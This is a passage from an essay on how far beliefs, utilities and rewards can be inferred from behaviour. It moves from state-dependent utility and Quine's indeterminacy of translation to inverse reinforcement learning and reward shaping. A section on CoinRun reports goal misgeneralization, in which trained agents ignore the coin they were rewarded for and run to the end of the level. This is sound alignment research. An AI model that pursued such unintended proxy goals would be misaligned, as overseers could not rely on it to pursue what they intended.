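| **Gloomy account: probability** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Umbrella | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

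On the even account she is unsure whether it will rain and hates getting wet, while on the gloomy account she expects rain and doesn't mind it very much. Neither extra options nor bets will show which account is right. A raincoat worth 6 in the rain and 7 in the dry on the even account has an expected utility of 6.5 on that account and 2.6 on the gloomy one, and it comes first on both. Or suppose she doesn't care whether a small bet pays her a pound if it rains or a pound if it stays dry. The even account explains this by saying she thinks the two equally likely, and the gloomy account by saying she thinks rain four times as likely but values a pound in the rain only a quarter as much as a pound in the dry.

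New information doesn't by itself tell the two accounts apart either. If she sees a barometer reading that is four times as common before rain as before dry weather, the odds of rain rise from 1:1 to 4:1 on the even account and from 4:1 to 16:1 on the gloomy one. The odds still differ by a factor of four, and the same utilities still offset the difference. Since k can take any positive value in each state, an observer could start with any beliefs that give every state some chance and work out desires that fit her choices.

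All of this takes for granted that she maximises expected utility. If she might be choosing badly, many more accounts fit.

### When a pound is worth more in one state than in another

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gives conditions on a person's choices under which exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is fixed except for its scale, represents them. Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) explains that this does not fully solve the problem, because the probability is unique only if a given consequence has the same utility in every state. That assumption rules out the gloomy account, on which a pound is worth less in the rain. But Savage's conditions on choice don't imply the assumption, since a gloomy person and an even person make the same choices and so both satisfy them. Edi Karni, who has worked on the problem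 for decades, calls the constant utility a convention.

Robert Aumann put the difficulty to Savage in a letter about a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. If losing her would ruin his life, his bets on the operation may depend more on what money would be worth to him if she died than on how likely he thinks she is to survive. Savage replied that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

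*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives a numerical example of a similar case. A man is paralysed, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within the year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An economist who assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers concludes that she thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. In fact, she offers so little because an extra dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers and they can enjoy it together.

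Some effects of this kind can be detected from behaviour. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers several ways Aumann's husband, whom he calls Mr Smith, might react to his wife's death. Suppose Mr Smith would become cautious, so that an amount x would be worth only √x to him. He thinks the operation has an even chance of failing and a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in some particular way. With £100 at stake, a bet on that kind of success is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and a bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he seems to think failure less likely. With £9 at stake, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he seems to think failure more likely. An observer who saw both choices would know that something was wrong with the method. The rescaling in the umbrella case cannot be detected this way, because it multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same number.

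Offering bets only in a good whose value is constant would require a way to identify that good. Baccelli illustrates the difficulty with an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Suppose a pound will buy one dollar if a trade deal is signed and half a dollar if it isn't, and that someone doesn't care whether she bets £10 on the signing or £10 against it. If pounds have a constant value for her, she thinks the signing has a chance of a half. But £10 is $10 if the deal is signed and $5 if it isn't. If dollars have a constant value for her, she is indifferent between $10 on the signing and $5 against it, so she thinks its chance is a third. Both assumptions fit the same bets, so the bets can't show which currency has constant value for her.

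### Ranking things nobody can choose

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) starts from a richer ranking, a person's preferences among propositions, including ones she can do nothing about, such as that it will rain. The theory gives each proposition X a probability P(X) and a desirability D(X). If X and Y are incompatible, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities.

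Ethan Bolker, a mathematician, worked out how far such a ranking fixes the numbers behind it. Given a rich enough set of propositions, another pair of functions P′ and D′ represents the same preferences exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

- P′(X) = P(X)(cD(X) + d)
- D′(X) = (aD(X) + b)/(cD(X) + d)

where ad − bc is positive, cD(X) + d is positive for every proposition she ranks, and cD(X) + d equals 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true. If c is 0, the probabilities don't change and the desirabilities change only in scale and starting point, as temperatures do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If c is not 0, the probabilities change too.

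This works because probabilities add up over incompatible propositions, and so do totals, where a proposition's total is its probability times its desirability. The new probability is c times the old total plus d times the old probability, and the new total is a times the old total plus b times the old probability. Both still add up, so the new desirabilities, which are the new totals divided by the new probabilities, are still weighted averages. They stay in the same order because (ax + b)/(cx + d) rises with the old desirability x under the conditions given.

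In the even account of the woman, suppose for Jeffrey's purposes that she also thinks it an even chance whether she'll take the umbrella, independently of the weather. Rain then has a desirability of 4, dry weather 7, and the certain proposition 5.5. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.45, the chance of rain falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. The desirability of taking the umbrella falls from 6 to about 5.71 and that of leaving it rises from 5 to about 5.26, so she still prefers to take it. The transformation makes the propositions she likes more probable and those she dislikes less probable, and moves the desirabilities closer together to compensate.

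But it cannot produce the gloomy account, because in Jeffrey's theory she can rank outcomes across states. On the even account, rain with an umbrella (8) is better than dry weather with a useless one (4). On the gloomy account it is worse, 2 against 4. The two accounts therefore differ on a preference, although she can never act on it because she can't choose the weather. If nothing she ranks is worse than 0 or better than 10, the conditions on c and d keep the chance of rain between about 0.36 and 0.67. If the desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c has to be 0 and the probabilities are unique.

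Baccelli points out that Jeffrey belongs to an introspective tradition, which doesn't try to infer preferences from choices. This approach is more precise because it uses extra evidence, and someone who relies strictly on observed behaviour would want to know where that evidence came from.

### What would separate the two accounts

One answer is to find cases in which the woman can affect the state. Economists call this moral hazard, and Jacques Drèze saw in 1961 that it was relevant to the problem. The rescaling worked because K was the same for every act, but K can vary if the act changes the probabilities.

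Suppose she can leave an hour later, when the chance of rain is 0.25 on the even account. On that account, leaving later without an umbrella is worth 7.5, leaving now with one is worth 6 and leaving later with one is worth 5. The gloomy account, with its own utilities, cannot give this order for any chance r of rain in an hour. For her to prefer leaving now with the umbrella, worth 2.4, to leaving later with it, worth 4 − 2r, r must be above 0.8. For her to prefer leaving later without it, worth 10(1 − r), to both, r must be below 0.76. These three options rule out every rescaled account on which the present chance of rain is two-thirds or more, and further choices could narrow the range.

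The gloomy account could still fit her choices if she cared about waiting itself, for instance because she hates the office in the evening. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) describes this kind of dependence on the act as another, lesser-known reason why infinitely many representations fit the same preferences. Baccelli had argued in 2019 that beliefs can sometimes be identified even when people cannot influence the state, and that the problem of identifying them is less severe for some theories that depart from expected utility.

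A simpler test is to ask what she would do if the chance of rain were 0.6. She should take the umbrella on the even account, where she takes it whenever the chance is above about 0.43, but leave it on the gloomy account, where the chance must be above 0.75. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, build a theory on such hypothetical preferences. Besides the usual conditions, they require that a person's actual preferences be consistent with those she would have if each state had a given hypothetical probability, and they derive her probabilities and utilities together.

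The question needn't stay hypothetical, since a good forecaster might tell her that the chance of rain is 0.6. But the observer then has to assume that she believes the forecaster. A defender of the gloomy account can say that on hearing 0.6 she thinks the chance is about 0.86, because she always overestimates the chance of rain.

Tsakas makes the same trade more carefully in his own solution, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the paralysed man enters a trial in which a fair draw gives him either a new drug or a placebo. His wife knows about the draw but not its result, and thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovering from 10 to 40 per cent. (The second figure is mine.) An experimenter offers her two sets of bets on whether he had the placebo. One set is cancelled unless he recovers, and the other is cancelled if he does. Within each set, money changes hands in only one state of health,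 so it doesn't matter if she values money more in one state than in the other. Her bets show that she thinks the chance he had the placebo is 0.2 if he recovers and 0.6 if he doesn't.

The overall chance of the placebo is 0.5, so the overall probability she gives to her husband's recovery, r, must satisfy 0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.5, which makes r equal to 0.25. The probability she gives to his both recovering and having had the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing this by 0.5 gives 0.1, the probability she gives to his recovering without the drug.

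The economist who credited her with a belief of 90 per cent can account for all these bets too, but he then has to say that she thinks the chance her husband got the placebo is about 21 per cent, although she knows the draw was fair. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, admits that his method also has to assume something no choice can test, that given her husband's state of health she doesn't care which treatment he had. He argues that this is much easier to believe than that she doesn't care about her husband's health.

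So the rival accounts can always be saved, but only by giving the woman strange opinions about forecasters, or the wife strange opinions about a fair draw. These opinions make the person less reasonable, whereas a translator who saves the rabbit-part manual by changing how he translates the words for "same" and "some" only makes his manual clumsier.

The obvious test is to ask the woman how likely she thinks rain is. Many economists exclude her answer because they count only choices as evidence. Quine also counted what a speaker is disposed to say as behaviour, so if she would assent to "Rain is as likely as not", that is as much part of his evidence as her taking the umbrella. By his standard the even and gloomy accounts don't fit the facts about an English speaker equally well, because she is disposed to give an answer that suits one of them better.

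The two problems combine when the speaker is foreign. Suppose she uses the word "tavi" to compare prospects and says that rain is tavi with dry weather. One translator takes "tavi" to mean "as likely as" and arrives at the even account. Another takes it to mean "as good to bet on as", which also fits the gloomy account, since a pound on rain and a pound on dry weather are worth the same to her on both accounts. The two translations agree where nobody cares about the outcome, as with the number of beans in a jar. A complete manual of the second kind would have to identify some other way she talks about likelihood, or conclude that she has none, and nobody has tried to write one.

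### What preferences are

Whether these gaps are indeterminate or merely underdetermined depends on what a preference is. Franz Dietrich and Christian List's *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016) distinguishes two views. Behaviourists think that preferences and beliefs are only constructs for redescribing what people do. Mentalists think they are real phenomena that explain behaviour, and that economists posit them as physicists posit electrons.

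For a behaviourist who counts only choices between acts, nothing decides between the even account and the gloomy one. The accounts also meet the stronger test for there being no fact of the matter, because the formula with k(s) would turn one into the other whatever she chose. But this makes it hard to see them as rivals. If by a probability of 0.8 we mean only a figure in a summary of her choices, then someone who says 0.8 and someone who says 0.5 are using different scales, like people who quote the same price in pounds and in dollars. Tsakas describes theorists who held essentially this view early on. They treated constant utility as a normalisation and thought it didn't matter that the probabilities might differ from the person's actual beliefs, because every representation predicts the same choices.

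Tsakas objects that we often want someone's beliefs for other purposes. In his example, the paralysed man's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80 per cent, and relies on the wife's opinion. An employer who inferred a 90 per cent chance from her insurance decision would be badly mistaken. This shows that people need more than a summary of choices, though it doesn't prove that the wife has an exact probability in mind.

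A mentalist thinks one of the two accounts is false, even if none of the woman's choices will ever show which. Hausman holds that preferences are comparative evaluations that take into account everything the person thinks relevant, and that they lead to choices only together with beliefs. Romeo's choice is hard to describe in any other way. On the mentalist view, the gap is underdetermination, and the woman's degree of belief is like the date on the melted coin, except that we can still ask her about it.

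Dietrich and List defend mentalism by arguing that our best explanations of behaviour refer to beliefs and preferences, and that nothing in scientific practice requires economists to look only at choices. Quine accepted numbers and electrons for much the same reason, so he needed a further reason to reject beliefs. His reason was that reports of belief depend on a translation manual. This objection has little force when we describe the beliefs of an English-speaking neighbour whose words we take as they stand.

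Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) takes a position between these. She accepts that economists have to mention some mental states to say which options a person is choosing between, as Romeo's case suggests, but she thinks they can still treat preference itself as a matter of behaviour. A theorist who follows her could hold that there is a fact about what Romeo thought he was choosing and still regard the exact numbers in the umbrella table as part of a summary. That position seems coherent, but it makes the woman's answer to "How likely is rain?" hard to ignore. If Romeo's belief about Juliet counts when we describe his choice, it is odd for the woman's belief about the weather not to count.

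Mentalism is the more plausible view of people who can talk, and it doesn't require their beliefs to be exact. If someone thinks rain is as likely as not, there may be nothing they would say or do that favours a probability of 0.5 over 0.52. There may then be no fact about which is right, but a mentalist can accept this and still hold that 0.5 describes the belief better than 0.8.

Animals are the hardest cases for the mentalist. A fox that goes to a distant burrow instead of a nearby one may think it is more likely to find a rabbit there, or may only want that burrow's rabbits more. Experimenters could vary the distance and the number of rabbits to find out what the fox has learned about each burrow, but the fox can't tell them how likely it thought it was to find a rabbit. If its brain doesn't record likelihood and value separately, the mentalist would have to explain what her claim about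 the fox's belief describes.

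## Inverse reinforcement learning: many rewards for one course of behaviour

The even and gloomy accounts of the woman with the umbrella both fitted her choices because her beliefs about the weather were unknown. Most IRL researchers avoid that problem by assuming that the agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, and that the observer knows this too. They also give the observer much more evidence than one choice, often the agent's entire policy, but the observer still can't work out the reward.

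### Rewards that fit a policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for an agent that earns a reward R(s) on arriving in each state s. Write those rewards as a column R. Let P_π be the table of chances of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows the policy π, and P_a the same table when it takes action a. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

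(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R adds up the discounted rewards that the agent can expect from each state onwards if it keeps to π. Multiplying it by P_a gives the agent's prospects if it does a once and then returns to π. So the condition is that no single departure from the policy pays.

Usually a whole region of reward functions satisfies these inequalities. The region always includes the function that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls such solutions silly. To avoid them, Ng and Russell look for the reward function under which the observed actions outperform the alternatives by the widest margin, and they favour functions that are zero in most states. Like the linguist's expectation that a short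 word refers to a whole animal, this is a working rule for choosing among options that fit the behaviour equally well.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't rule out the zero reward either. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may do anything, including exactly what an agent with preferences would do, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge some agents that do have preferences. Amin and Singh therefore require the algorithm to identify the reward of every agent that has preferences, and allow it to return any answer for an indifferent one.

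The zero reward permits every policy, but it gives no reason to expect one policy over another. If the woman were indifferent between the park and the busy road and chose at random each evening, she would take the park twenty evenings running about once in a million times. Many IRL methods use this idea by assuming that the agent takes better actions more often than worse ones, without always taking the best. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that in one such framework, known as maximum entropy, a constant reward can't account for every behaviour. It also says that the usual example of the constant reward has wrongly led people to think that rewards can never be identified.

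### Moving rewards from one step to another

A subtler ambiguity survives that change of model. Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each state, and define a new reward function by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the agent moves from state s to state s′, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) to its reward and subtracts Φ(s). Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

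Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the added rewards cancel. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later state, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The ranking of policies from any starting point therefore stays the same, whatever the transition probabilities.

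Suppose a woman is either at home or in the shop, and at each step she can stay or go to the other place. The discount factor is 0.9. Under R, the reward is 1 for each step that ends in the shop. Let Φ be 10 for the shop and 0 for home.

| Step | R | Calculation | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to shop | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 | 10 |
| Staying in the shop | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 | 0 |
| Shop to home | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 | −10 |
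| Staying at home | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |

The totals for three plans come out as follows.

| Plan | From home: R | From home: R′ | From the shop: R | From the shop: R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get to the shop and stay | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Move at every step | 5.26 | 5.26 | 4.74 | −5.26 |
| Get home and stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

For plans that start from the shop, every total is 10 lower under R′, so their order is the same and she should still go to the shop and stay there.

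The two functions seem to be about different things. Under R, she likes being in the shop. Under R′, she likes arriving, doesn't care about being there, and hates leaving. Changing the journey will not reveal which is true. For example, if half her attempts to reach the shop fail because of an icy hill and leave her at home, setting out is worth 9.09 under both functions.

The 1999 paper also proves a converse. Unless one knows more about the environment, any change to the rewards besides shaping or multiplying them all by a positive number may alter the best policy.

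Under the two tests from Taylor's discussion of Quine, R and R′ both fit the actual facts, and however she behaved, either both would fit or neither would. Shaping changes the rewards for individual steps but keeps the ranking of whole courses of behaviour, much as Quine's proxy functions change what words refer to but keep the truth values of whole sentences. If a reward function is only a summary of choices, R and R′ are the same summary written in two ways, like a length given in metres and in feet. If it is meant to record how much she enjoys each moment, they describe different afternoons, one steadily pleasant and the other with a single thrill at the door, though she can make the same choices on both.

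### Ambiguity that a new environment removes

If there is a cinema across a river with no bridge, the observer can give it any reward, however high or low, and the woman's walks will still fit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for the maximum-entropy model in a fixed environment, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping, by changes to what the agent never visits, or both. Economists and computer scientists had already proved similar results for simpler settings.

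If there were a bridge, her choices would limit which rewards we could assign to the cinema, much as the underpass would show why she walks through the park, but no new route would let us tell R from R′.

Amin and Singh draw this distinction in general terms. They call ambiguity representational if no environment could remove it, and experimental if observing the agent in a suitable environment would. Their rewards depend only on the state, so shaping doesn't arise. Representational ambiguity is then limited to the zero reward, the choice of units and a constant added to every state's reward, and they regard it as superficial.

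Their example of the experimental kind is an agent on a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller one at another square, y, which the agent passes through whenever a shortest path to x allows. The observer can find out by rearranging the walls. In one maze she sees the agent head for y, and in another it prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, so she also learns how the two rewards compare.

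### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known illustration of experimental ambiguity comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by collecting a single coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others.

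Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the networks still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Networks trained with the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of levels did this much less often.

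During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, just as undetached rabbit parts are always where a rabbit is, so rewarding the agent for touching the coin also rewarded it for reaching the end. The programmers could separate these two candidates by making new levels with the coin elsewhere. The linguist can't separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts by finding different rabbits, because a part that moves away from its rabbit is no longer undetached.

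The test with moved coins still fits several descriptions of what the agents pursue. They might have learned to move right, or to find a tall wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agents went straight through it in all 114 cases in which they reached it, which fits moving right. Someone could still claim that the agents wanted the coin and mistakenly believed it lay further on. As in the umbrella problem, an odd belief offsets a change of goal, and it would take more tests to make the belief look absurd.

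Langosco and colleagues used a network with two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Yet when the wall was permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the actor moved past that spot. The network's goal is the wall if we judge by the critic's estimates, but moving right if we judge by the actor's moves. The experimenters could settle their original question by moving the coin, but here the moves and the estimates are both known, and it is still unsettled which of them the word "goal" should describe.

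Langosco and colleagues treat goals as a matter of behaviour. They ask whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward or if it is following a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They tried the method on simulated paths in a small grid. When the agent reliably headed for the wrong square, the probability that it was goal-directed was 0.9999, the same as when it found the right one. When it wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is only practical in very small worlds.

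In a similar experiment, agents learned to reach a diagonal yellow line in a maze. Offered a red line or a yellow gem, they went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had not favoured colour over shape, so their preference came from the learning method or the network's design. In translation, the evidence doesn't settle the linguist's choice either. Her own habits do, and they give her no information about the speaker. The bias towards colour, by contrast, helped shape the network itself, which now has dispositions that an observer can be right or wrong about.

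Later researchers confirmed the CoinRun result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread evenly over its last fifth. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, counted how often a standard agent got a randomly placed coin. It did so in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels, against 55.50 per cent for a simple program that always headed right. The small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters, since the researchers saw the agent jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

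Armstrong and colleagues then ran their own system on unrewarded images from 50 of the new levels. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person looked at a typical image for each and chose the coin. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 65.42 per cent for an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates without a person's choice. These results deserve some caution because they come from a company reporting on its own unpublished algorithm in a single game. The method works because some pictures show the coin away from the right-hand end. It could not separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because any picture of one is also a picture of the other.

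### How much ambiguity a use can tolerate

To make their test for harmless ambiguity exact, Skalse and colleagues treat both the evidence and its intended use as functions of the reward. Let f(R) be the evidence that a reward function R would generate if an observer could collect it without limit, such as an optimal policy or a set of comparisons. Let g(R) be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward, such as a policy for a robot. The evidence is good enough for the use if, for any two reward functions,

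f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Each function sorts all possible rewards into groups that give the same output. In the shop example, R and R′ fall into the same group under both functions if the evidence is the woman's policy and the use is programming a robot to do her shopping, because the robot will behave correctly with either reward. If the use is instead to report how much she enjoyed Tuesday, the function for that use puts them in different groups.

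Skalse and colleagues worked out the groups for many kinds of evidence. Some of their results, for unlimited data from one environment, are these:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that sometimes takes each of the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of an agent that takes better actions more often | Shaping, and changes that keep each action's average reward |
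| Error-prone comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of the same stretches | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes more |

The first row excludes the zero reward for most policies, because an agent with nothing to gain would take every action some of the time. In the last two rows, surprisingly, mistakes make the evidence better. Suppose someone who compares two stretches of behaviour picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when it is worth one point more, and 95 per cent when it is worth three points more. The observer can infer how much better one stretch is from how often the person errs, whereas the choices of a person who never errs reveal only how the stretches rank. This inference depends on errors following the assumed formula exactly, as Skalse and colleagues stress.

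Comparing short stretches of behaviour can also distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. If someone can say whether one step of arriving in the shop is better than one step of staying there, ignoring what follows, their answer separates R′, which gives 10 for arriving and 0 for staying, from R, which gives 1 for each. But nobody chooses a single step without its consequences, so the extra precision comes from evidence that goes beyond choice, as it does with Jeffrey's ranking of propositions.

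The model in the second row has two competing interpretations. Computer scientists often describe the agent as choosing with some randomness. According to Rawat and Rust, economists instead assume that the agent always takes the best action but knows something the observer can't see, and under a standard assumption about these hidden factors they arrive at the same formula for the choices. The observer therefore can't tell from the data whether the agent chooses with some randomness or acts on hidden information.

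The phrase about average rewards in the second row matters when the environment changes. Suppose a bus takes the woman to the shop half the time and to the market half the time. If the shop's reward is 4 and the market's is 0, a ride is worth 2 on average. It is also worth 2 if the rewards are 0 and 4, or 100 and −96. Her willingness to board fits all three pairs of rewards. If the bus company then makes the shop the only stop, a ride is worth 4, 0 or 100, depending on which pair is correct.

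Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose rewards can depend on an action's outcome, and the probabilities of its outcomes differ between the old environment and the new one. Then, for any value the action might have in the new environment, there is a reward function that gives it that value and still fits the behaviour in the old one. So a reward function learned from behaviour in one environment can be perfectly adequate there and worthless in another, even with unlimited data. Predictions like the one about Danish car taxes can fail in this way unless the researcher assumes more about the rewards.

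### What narrows the ambiguity

The obvious remedy is to watch the agent in several environments. Amin and Singh describe how an experimenter who controlled every transition could work out what each place is worth to the agent. She first has the agent choose between pairs of places, halving the list each round, until she knows the best and the worst. For every other place, she then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst place with probability α and otherwise to the best. On a scale from 0 for the worst place to 1 for the best, a place is worth 0.3 if the agent is indifferent when α is 0.7. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of places.

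They admit that nobody has such control over an agent's surroundings, so they also simulated an experimenter who can only put up walls. On a grid of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. From a single maze, the best standard method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They then let the experimenter choose each new maze based on the earlier ones, to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

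More data doesn't help if it comes from the wrong environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same kinds of square in different layouts. Even unlimited feedback from the first grid doesn't rule out rewards that would mislead an agent in the second, while feedback from the second yields a reward that works in both.

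Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, for agents that choose with some randomness, an observer can resolve the ambiguity by seeing them act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments. This is compatible with the claim that shaping survives every change of environment, because in the paper's setting a reward depends only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. Suppose the woman on the icy hill earns her points for setting out, whether or not she arrives. Under the version of R′ that pays 10 for setting out, she should walk out of the shop, accept the loss of 10, and go home to set out again, because she can now expect to make two attempts for each arrival. Under the version of R that pays 1, she should stay where she is. So whether a new environment can expose the difference depends on which kind of thing the theorist has chosen in advance to reward.

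Cao and colleagues also showed that two discount factors are enough. If the woman's discount factor were 0.5 instead of 0.9, going to the shop and staying would be worth 2 under R and still 10 under R′. She would then accept a fare of 5 points under R′ but refuse it under R. A programmer can set a machine's discount factor, but an observer of people would have to find someone whose patience had changed while their tastes had not.

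Laidlaw and Russell (2021) argue in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that uncertainty also helps us infer preferences, using the example of quarantine. Any official would release a traveller known to be healthy, so we learn nothing from that decision about how she weighs public health against freedom of movement. When the test results are missing, officials with different priorities may decide differently. An official who minimises expected harm detains anyone whose chance of infection exceeds some threshold c. If she detains people at 30 per cent and releases them at 20 per cent, she regards releasing an infected person as between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as detaining a healthy one. If she always knew who was infected, her decisions would be consistent with any c between 0 and 1.

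Laidlaw and Russell expected readers to be surprised that uncertainty makes preferences easier to infer. But their result assumes that the observer knows the probabilities the official acts on. If the official privately thinks the disease is twice as common as it is, the observer will misjudge her priorities.

When researchers cannot run experiments, they settle the question by convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the failure to identify a reward "a fact about the model" and describes two normalisations that deal with it, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. A common convention fixes the reward of one action at zero in every state. If an observer of the shop decides that staying put has zero reward, the only shaped reward that qualifies is R′. If she decides that a step's reward depends only on where it ends, she gets R, up to a constant.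 Both decisions seem harmless, but they give opposite answers about whether the woman likes being in the shop.

Recent work on more complicated settings has also had to aim for less. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies players who respond to each other's strategies. Observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover a player's exact reward, so the paper looks for a reward that preserves the player's best responses. It finds that a fixed pair can be too little evidence even for that.

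### The assumption of a true reward

Skalse and colleagues assume a true reward function, R*, and define the evidence as whatever R* would generate. This is unobjectionable in a simulation. Amin and Singh could say that a method had misjudged a square by 5 points because they had assigned the points themselves. Nobody has assigned a reward function to a woman who goes to the shop, so an inference about her rewards can't be checked in the same way.

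Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recognise that the assumption matters more for some purposes than for others. Someone who wants a machine to imitate a person needs only a reward that produces the right behaviour, whether or not it matches what the person was after, but someone who wants to understand the person needs a reward that captures her true intentions. They write mainly for readers with the second aim. They expect the ambiguity to be irreducible because, intuitively, people can have several reasons for doing the same thing. Skalse (2025) takes the same position in an Oxford thesis with the same title.

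Quine would deny that a person has a true reward function, just as he denied that there is a true translation behind a speaker's dispositions. He could still accept all the mathematics. "The evidence determines R* up to shaping" can be rewritten as "if one reward function fits the evidence, so does every shaped version of it", which doesn't mention a true reward function. He could also accept that there are facts about the cinema and the coin, because the woman and the network already have dispositions that a bridge or a new level would reveal.

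He would disagree with Skalse and Abate about R and R′, much as behaviourists and mentalists disagree about the umbrella. The theorems don't settle this, because they only describe which reward functions fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate's appeal to different reasons for one action is more persuasive about the walk through the park than about the shop. If she walks through the park because she enjoys the trees, she would act differently in some situations than if she does so because she dislikes the traffic. But she would act the same in every situation whether she likes arriving at the shop or likes being there, provided the amounts of reward are adjusted to match. Anyone who believes in a true reward therefore has to say what else about her makes one of them correct.

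## Reversed rewards: separating what someone wants from how well they pursue it

The inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods described so far assume that an agent chooses the best action, or that its mistakes follow a known formula. People's mistakes are less regular. An observer who doesn't know how well a person chooses must infer from their behaviour both what they want and how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NeurIPS 2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that in this case behaviour alone puts no limit on what the person might want, and argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't either.

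### A second slice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair, a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner is the procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's good sense and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, so she can already predict everything the person will do and learns nothing by watching longer.

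The basic result is that any reward function, however unsuitable, is compatible with any person's behaviour. The proof takes one line. For any policy, there is a planner that responds to every reward function with that policy, so pairing this planner with any reward function produces the policy.

Suppose Martin has eaten one slice of cake and takes a second. Most people would guess that he enjoys the taste, will feel ill later, and isn't giving later much thought. We can represent this guess by saying that eating earns him 0.3 now and −0.5 later, and that he counts later rewards at only 40 per cent of their size. Eating then seems to him to be worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so he prefers it to stopping, which earns 0. If he counted the later reward in full, eating would be worth −0.2. We can call this combination of rewards and discounting the short-sighted pair. At least four other pairs also fit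 what he did.

| Pair | Reward for eating | How he chooses | What a helper who maximised the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 0.3 now, −0.5 later | Takes the action that looks best, counting later rewards at 40 per cent | Clear the cake away |
| Perfect | 1 | Takes the best action | Serve the slice |
| Indifferent | 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards are | Anything at all |
| Reversed perfect | −1 | Takes the worst action | Clear the cake away, and prevent everything else he does |
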